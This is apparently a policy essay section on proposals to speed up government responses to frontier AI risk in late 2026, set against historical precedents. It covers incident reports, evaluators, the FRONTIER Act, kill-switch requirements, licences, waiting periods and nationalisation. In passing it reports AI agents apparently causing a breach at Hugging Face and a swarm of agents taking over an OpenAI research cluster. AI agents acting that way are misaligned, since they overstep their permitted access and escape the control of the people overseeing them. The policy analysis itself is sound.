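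Acceleration also makes abuse of public power harder to correct. At ten times the normal pace, a four-year presidential term would hold forty years' worth of change, and voters would get their say only at the end. Courts would be too slow to help much. At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon's label on Anthropic was nine months old and its lawfulness was still in dispute. At ten times the pace, those nine months would hold about seven and a half years of change.

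## Proposals to shorten the delay before a crisis

The delays in the older cases had several parts, and the proposals circulating at the end of 2026 would shorten different parts. Some would help officials learn of a danger sooner or let them act without a new statute. Others would set the date of a review in advance, slow the technology, or have the state take ownership of the companies.

| Proposal | What it would shorten | Progress by December 2026 |
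|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | The wait before officials learn of a danger | Law in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
| Embedded outside evaluators | The same | Voluntary at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Congressional commission | The time Congress needs to write a good law | Proposed in October |
| Power to suspend development | Response time | In a House bill |
| Compulsory means of shutting a model down | The time from an order to obedience | In a House bill |
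| Licences that lapse | The wait for a trigger | Tried on the East India Company |
| Waiting periods and capability limits | The change that happens during the delay | A 14-day rule at Anthropic |
| Public ownership | The time from a statute to effective control | Proposed by writers and politicians on the left |

### Earlier notice

Incident reports help most when nobody outside the company can see what went wrong. A reporting deadline would have saved little time in July, when Hugging Face told the public about the breach before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The case for a deadline is stronger in another incident, in which Wiblin says a swarm of AI agents took over an OpenAI research cluster and the public still doesn't have the full story. He sees signs that a requirement to report incidents to Congress could attract enough votes to survive a veto.

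Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants officials to hear about dangers before there is an incident. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, sets out five principles for a law on frontier developers. The first would require a company to assess a new model's risks whenever it began to train the model or use it internally, not only at release, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. This would close a gap, because much of the risk now arises inside the companies, as the July breach showed.

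However, a company writes its own risk assessment. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety document written for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy.

Amodei proposes requiring every frontier developer to admit outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, on the model of bank supervision. The evaluators could be officials or private organisations licensed by the government. The panic of 1907 is a fair argument for this arrangement, because Benjamin Strong had to judge the Knickerbocker's books within hours and couldn't. An examiner who had worked there for a year might already have known what condition they were in.

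Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to admit them too. Mowshowitz says neither company has given them the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report in November suggest the same problem. While access is voluntary, the company decides what the evaluator may see and publish, but a statute could change that.

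Congress can also get information through hearings, which need no new law and which a president can't veto. Wiblin suggests calling company staff to testify under oath about which models their companies are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety tests. But when the Pujo committee held hearings, the banks refused to hand over much of what it wanted.

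*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (23 October 2026), by Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, proposes a bipartisan commission to turn such information into a law. Its members would be committee leaders, former officials, developers and independent experts, and it would make a first report within six months. It would cover the federal government's role and what it can already do, the duties of developers and of the businesses that use their models, how to share information about risks, and which international agreements are most urgent. Baird would require embedded reviewers and government safety reviews without waiting for the commission.

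Baird's main precedent is the response to the attacks of September 2001. She helped convene a private task force in April 2002, and within six months it had produced a plan for sharing intelligence. The official commission on the attacks later incorporated its ideas. But Congress did not pass the resulting law until December 2004, more than three years after the attacks, though it had dealt with airport screening in 69 days. The monetary commission of 1908 took even longer. Commissions seem to improve laws more reliably than they speed them up. If the new Congress set one up in its first week, the first report would arrive in July 2027.

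### Powers that exist before the emergency

Congress gave Woodrow Wilson the power to take over the railroads a year before he did so in 1917. It had not given Harry Truman the power to seize the steel mills, so he had to give them back. The FRONTIER Act would give the government a standing power over AI developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. They had circulated a draft AI bill in June, before the Hugging Face breach.

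According to WLRN, the Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess the companies. The amount of auditing would depend on a developer's revenue and resources. If a company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its AI development, and a company that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties. This power would cover the training of models that nobody outside the company had used, whereas the June order against Fable 5 governed only who could use two finished models.

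The most important word in that clause is probably "imminent". It limits a hostile official, because a company could argue in court that no disaster was close. It also makes the power hard to use against the dangers that worry people most. A company may hold for months a model that is good at designing weapons without any particular catastrophe being imminent, and once one is, a suspension may come too late. Trahan was rewriting her proposal after the election, so the standard may change.

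Amodei goes further. He wants an agency to set capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires, and to block the training or use of any model that passes a threshold without the required safeguards, whether or not a disaster is near. He suggests CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. Baird points out that its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, builds consensus about standards and has never been a regulator, so the centre would have to learn to refuse companies. But this arrangement worked for drugs after 1938, because a company has to satisfy the agency before acting.

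An October bill drafted by Anthropic would set a different threshold. As the journalist Spencer Ackerman describes it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), regulators could block a model's release if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to hurt the first 50. That is an unfair reading of the law, since victims could still sue, and Amodei opposes any weakening of that right. But it is a reasonable complaint about where a regulator's power would begin, given that the elixir of 1937 killed only about 100 people.

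A second House bill deals with companies' ability to obey government orders. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend them or shut them down, including by cutting off users. In June, Anthropic could not tell foreign users of Fable 5 from American ones, so an order about foreigners led to a shutdown for everyone. A company that had built and tested finer controls could have obeyed the order as written. The shutdown methods the bill requires would work on a company's own computers, but they would not stop a stolen copy running elsewhere.

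A standing power helps only if the government is willing to use it. The Sherman Act went mostly unused against mergers for eleven years, until the presidency changed hands. In September, Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and the commerce secretary works for him. If the FRONTIER Act became law in 2027, the most likely outcome of a real warning might be that the official with the power to act would choose not to. Giving the power to an agency whose head the president can't easily dismiss would reduce that risk, but voters would also have less control over such an agency.

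Wiblin thinks the votes still missing for legislation will probably come after another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face breach. He wants people to draft good legislation now, while they can still think clearly. After the shock, he expects that more of the legislators involved will know little about AI, voters will be angry, and hurting the companies may become popular for its own sake. In 1937, Congress was already considering most of a drug law when the elixir poisonings happened, and it added the best clause afterwards. That is an argument for having several drafts ready, because nobody knows which problems the next accident will expose.

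### Licences that run out

The East India Company's privileges lapsed unless Parliament renewed them. The equivalent for AI would be a short-term licence to train or sell models above some level of capability. A company would have to apply for renewal before its licence ended, and the government could attach new conditions each time. Congress would not need a scandal to begin a review. Blocking a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one, so changing what happens when no bill passes could matter more than any particular rule.

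An AI company's licence would have to be far shorter than the East India Company's twenty-year charters. If technology changed ten times as fast as it did then, a two-year licence would span as much change as one of those charters. Officials would need a large staff to hold a serious review that often, since the review for the 1813 charter took a committee four years.

The threat to let a licence lapse also has to be believable. Parliament renewed the company's charter in 1793 with few changes because Britain was at war and needed the revenue. A government whose hospitals and army depended on a developer's models would also find it hard to let the licence lapse, and the developer would know it. The best time to introduce expiring licences is therefore before anyone depends on the licensed product.

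Government contracts already expire, and *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) suggests using them as governments once used charters. The working paper, written for the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, compares space companies with the chartered traders. It proposes that a government renew a contract only if the company has kept its systems compatible with its rivals' and shared data. This could work on SpaceX because much of the space business depends on public money. It would work much less well on AI developers. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, for example, was worth up to $200 million, a little more than the company now takes in on an average day.

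### Slowing the technology

The proposals described so far try to make the state act faster. Amodei had concluded by September that this would not be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His November essay proposes a specific rule. After training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to help build future frontier models for a set period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety research would probably be exempt.

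Suppose a company has a new model that makes research twice as fast as the old one did, and developing the next model would take 360 days with the old model's help. With no waiting period, the company finishes in 180 days. If it must wait 90 days before using the new model for research, it does 90 days' worth of the work at the old speed and the remaining 270 days' worth in 135 days, so it finishes after 225 days, 45 days later. If the new model instead makes research ten times as fast, the company needs 36 days without the wait and 117 with it. The rule slows development relatively little while AI is only a useful assistant, but more than triples the time when AI is doing nearly all the work.

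A ninety-day wait would still give legislators too little time. Congress took 102 days to pass the Interstate Commerce Act after the Wabash ruling, even though both chambers had already written bills. But the wait would give an agency time to study a model and decide whether to extend the period. Enforcing it would also require knowing which model wrote which piece of code, and that would probably take an evaluator inside the company.

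Anthropic already follows a weaker version of the rule. It keeps a new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. Diario TI reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and that Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

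Amodei argues that six weeks is a long delay in this industry because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Critics online suggested that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as a virtue. Outsiders can't easily check this, which is one reason a voluntary delay is a poor substitute for a rule. Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't enough and wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines.

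On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, its president Greg Brockman and the company. It announced no new delay. It pointed to the September pause, which it said had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI proposes that the industry limit how far AI can surpass people, and raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. It also proposes that a developer should have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, the first of which should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

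OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that, on average, the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower number is better. The company has decided to publish its own progress on the measure. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and is harder to dispute than an exam score. But it depends on the test text and on how a model divides words into tokens, so a regulator would have to fix both for every company. Perplexity may also miss much of a model's skill at long tasks, which comes from training done after the model has learned to predict text. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, and the thresholds would have to depend heavily on those.

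The two statements differ on who should set the limits. Amodei asks Congress for a law, while OpenAI's principles are shared standards among developers. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that Altman and the company's chief researcher, Jakub Pachocki, have also called for an international body that could slow development if necessary. Rivals have had trouble keeping agreements to hold back their products, as when members of the railroad pools cheated.

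In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans to permanently ban "superintelligence." According to their summary, the ban would cover systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that could dominate people. The idea is easy to explain, and Wiblin expects it to become the slogan after the next shock. As a legal standard, it resembles the 1887 requirement that railroad rates be "reasonable and just," because a court would have to decide which humans and which tasks to use for the comparison.

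Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz asks whether he would want a pause that included everybody. If so, he and Sanders disagree about whether China would join. If not, they disagree about whether anyone can build such systems safely, and Mowshowitz finds no argument in the essay that anyone can.

### Whether the leading firms would benefit

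The largest companies may benefit from the regulation they ask for. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, says that rules aimed at developers with large legal teams would let those developers write the rules and keep competitors out. The conservative blog Hot Air claims in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what today's best models use. Amodei says the rules he supports fall entirely or mostly on frontier companies, but if the blog's claim is right, the draft would also cover many smaller firms. Nobody has confirmed the claim independently, and the blog is hostile to Anthropic.

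Trump made the opposite objection, asking in September when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Investors don't seem to expect bankruptcy. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay and asked for binding rules, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's price can move for many reasons, but the rise fits Le Pogam's suspicion better than Trump's objection.

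Whether regulation would help incumbents depends on the details of each rule. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies to models that advance the frontier, so a company whose new model merely caught up with the leader's could use it at once. A law written that way would shrink the leader's advantage. If the law instead compared each model with the same company's previous one, every company would wait equally long and the order of the race would hardly change. A testing requirement with a large fixed cost would hurt small firms most.

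A company's position on preemption, a federal law's power to override state laws, is a better test of its motive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a June blueprint from a frontier developer, apparently OpenAI, that proposed putting California's, New York's and Illinois's laws into federal law and then barring the states from regulating the field. Companies would then have had one regulator to lobby instead of several. Amodei's November essay says that a federal law should set a minimum and leave the states free in most areas to demand more. A company that wanted only to entrench itself would have little reason to ask for that.

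The rules would also bind only American companies. Chinese developers publish cheap models that many American businesses already use, so slowing American developers might simply narrow their lead. Amodei would pair domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports and on Chinese firms' remote use of foreign data centres. He estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, which leaves room for only a few 90-day waits.

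### Public ownership

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman calls for the government to take the AI companies and pay their owners nothing, because he thinks regulation would leave a weapon under the companies' control. He describes this as a question of sovereignty. He adds that ownership would let the government see whether the laboratories are building something that could kill everyone or exaggerating to raise money, which outsiders can only guess.

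Government ownership could also shorten the years between a statute and effective control, which were the longest part of the delay in older cases, because the government would not have to sue a company to change its behavior.

Ackerman wrote his second article because readers of the first had mistaken nationalisation for a bailout. One reader told him how much France had paid for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. He wants the government to confiscate companies using the Defense Production Act. But the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and the Act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. The Act still lets presidents put government orders first and allocate scarce materials. At the offer price, buying Anthropic alone would cost about $1.5 trillion. Taking only the AI work of Google or Meta would mean separating it from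 their advertising businesses.

There are practical objections too. Researchers can resign, and a government that had just wiped out their shares would struggle to keep them. Foreign competitors would continue developing their models. The biggest objection is that the president would directly control the most capable models, and no company could refuse him. Russia's recovery of its oil fields similarly moved them from one small group to another.

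*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes safeguards for a public project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, without losing control of it. Work would have to stop at set risk thresholds, and either technical staff or leaders could start an emergency pause. Before each new stage, the project would have to make the case that continuing was safe. A board with binding authority would oversee it, and staff would have protected ways to dissent. Private companies could adopt nearly all of these measures today, which suggests that the checks matter more than whether the project is publicly or privately owned.

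Marcuzzi and Terzi suggest a modest form of government ownership, a minority stake that would carry strategic rights without day-to-day control. They note that the US government has already taken a share in the chip maker Intel. They also suggest putting a government representative on the board, citing the governor-general whom the Regulating Act imposed on the East India Company. That precedent is discouraging, because when the House of Commons asked for his recall nine years later, the company's shareholders overruled its directors and kept him in office.

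### Acting early, and guessing wrong

Marcuzzi and Terzi make the strongest historical case for not waiting. European governments tolerated the chartered companies because they feared that restraining them would help a rival power. By 1772 leading British figures thought the English company too big to fail, and the Dutch company was effectively bankrupt when the state nationalised it in 1795. Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that governments usually intervened only when they could no longer ignore the damage, by which time the companies' arrangements were hard to undo, so governments should regulate before commercial practices settle. They also doubt that any government will deliberately weaken its own champion during a race, so they favour measures that reduce the state's dependence, such as keeping a second supplier in business.

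The paper is about space, where SpaceX launched nearly 80 per cent of the world's mass to orbit in 2025. No AI developer is nearly as dominant, and the paper mentions AI only as a field where the same dynamic might appear. It also has no comparison with companies that a state restrained from the start, so it can't show what earlier regulation would have achieved. Acting early is also not enough. Parliament first intervened in Bengal within two years, and this mainly gave ministers a reason to protect the East India Company's income.

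Early rules can also fit badly. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's 2023 order covered no known model at the time. If Hot Air's figure for today's models is right, the best ones now use ten times that number, so the order would have covered every leading developer within about three years, and soon many firms that nobody had meant to regulate. A number in a statute stays until Congress changes it. After the rulings of 1897, Congress took between nine and thirteen years to correct a few words in the railroad law.

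One way round this is to legislate early for measures that will be useful however AI develops, and leave the rest open. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI call their approach "radical optionality", meaning policies that preserve flexibility while AI's path is uncertain. Incident reports, evaluators and a well-funded testing agency fit this approach. They impose little burden if the danger turns out to be smaller than people fear, and officials will need them if it doesn't. Waiting periods and licences impose a greater burden if the danger has been overestimated, but they would also be the hardest measures to introduce in a hurry, because they depend on knowing what each company is building.

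Flexibility means that someone in the executive branch decides how to use it. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process before an agency can block a model, so Le Pogam overstates the problem when he complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. Yet most of the difficulty is in that process. Letting a company delay an order for years in court would make the order as weak as the Interstate Commerce Commission's were in 1897, but allowing no delay at all would let an official use the order to punish a critic.

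The Hepburn Act offers a precedent for a compromise between the two House bills. Under the Act, an order took effect unless the company got a court to stop it. The order on Fable 5 never came before a judge. For AI, Congress could add a rule that a suspension ends after a month or two unless a judge extends it, and require the agency to publish its reasons.
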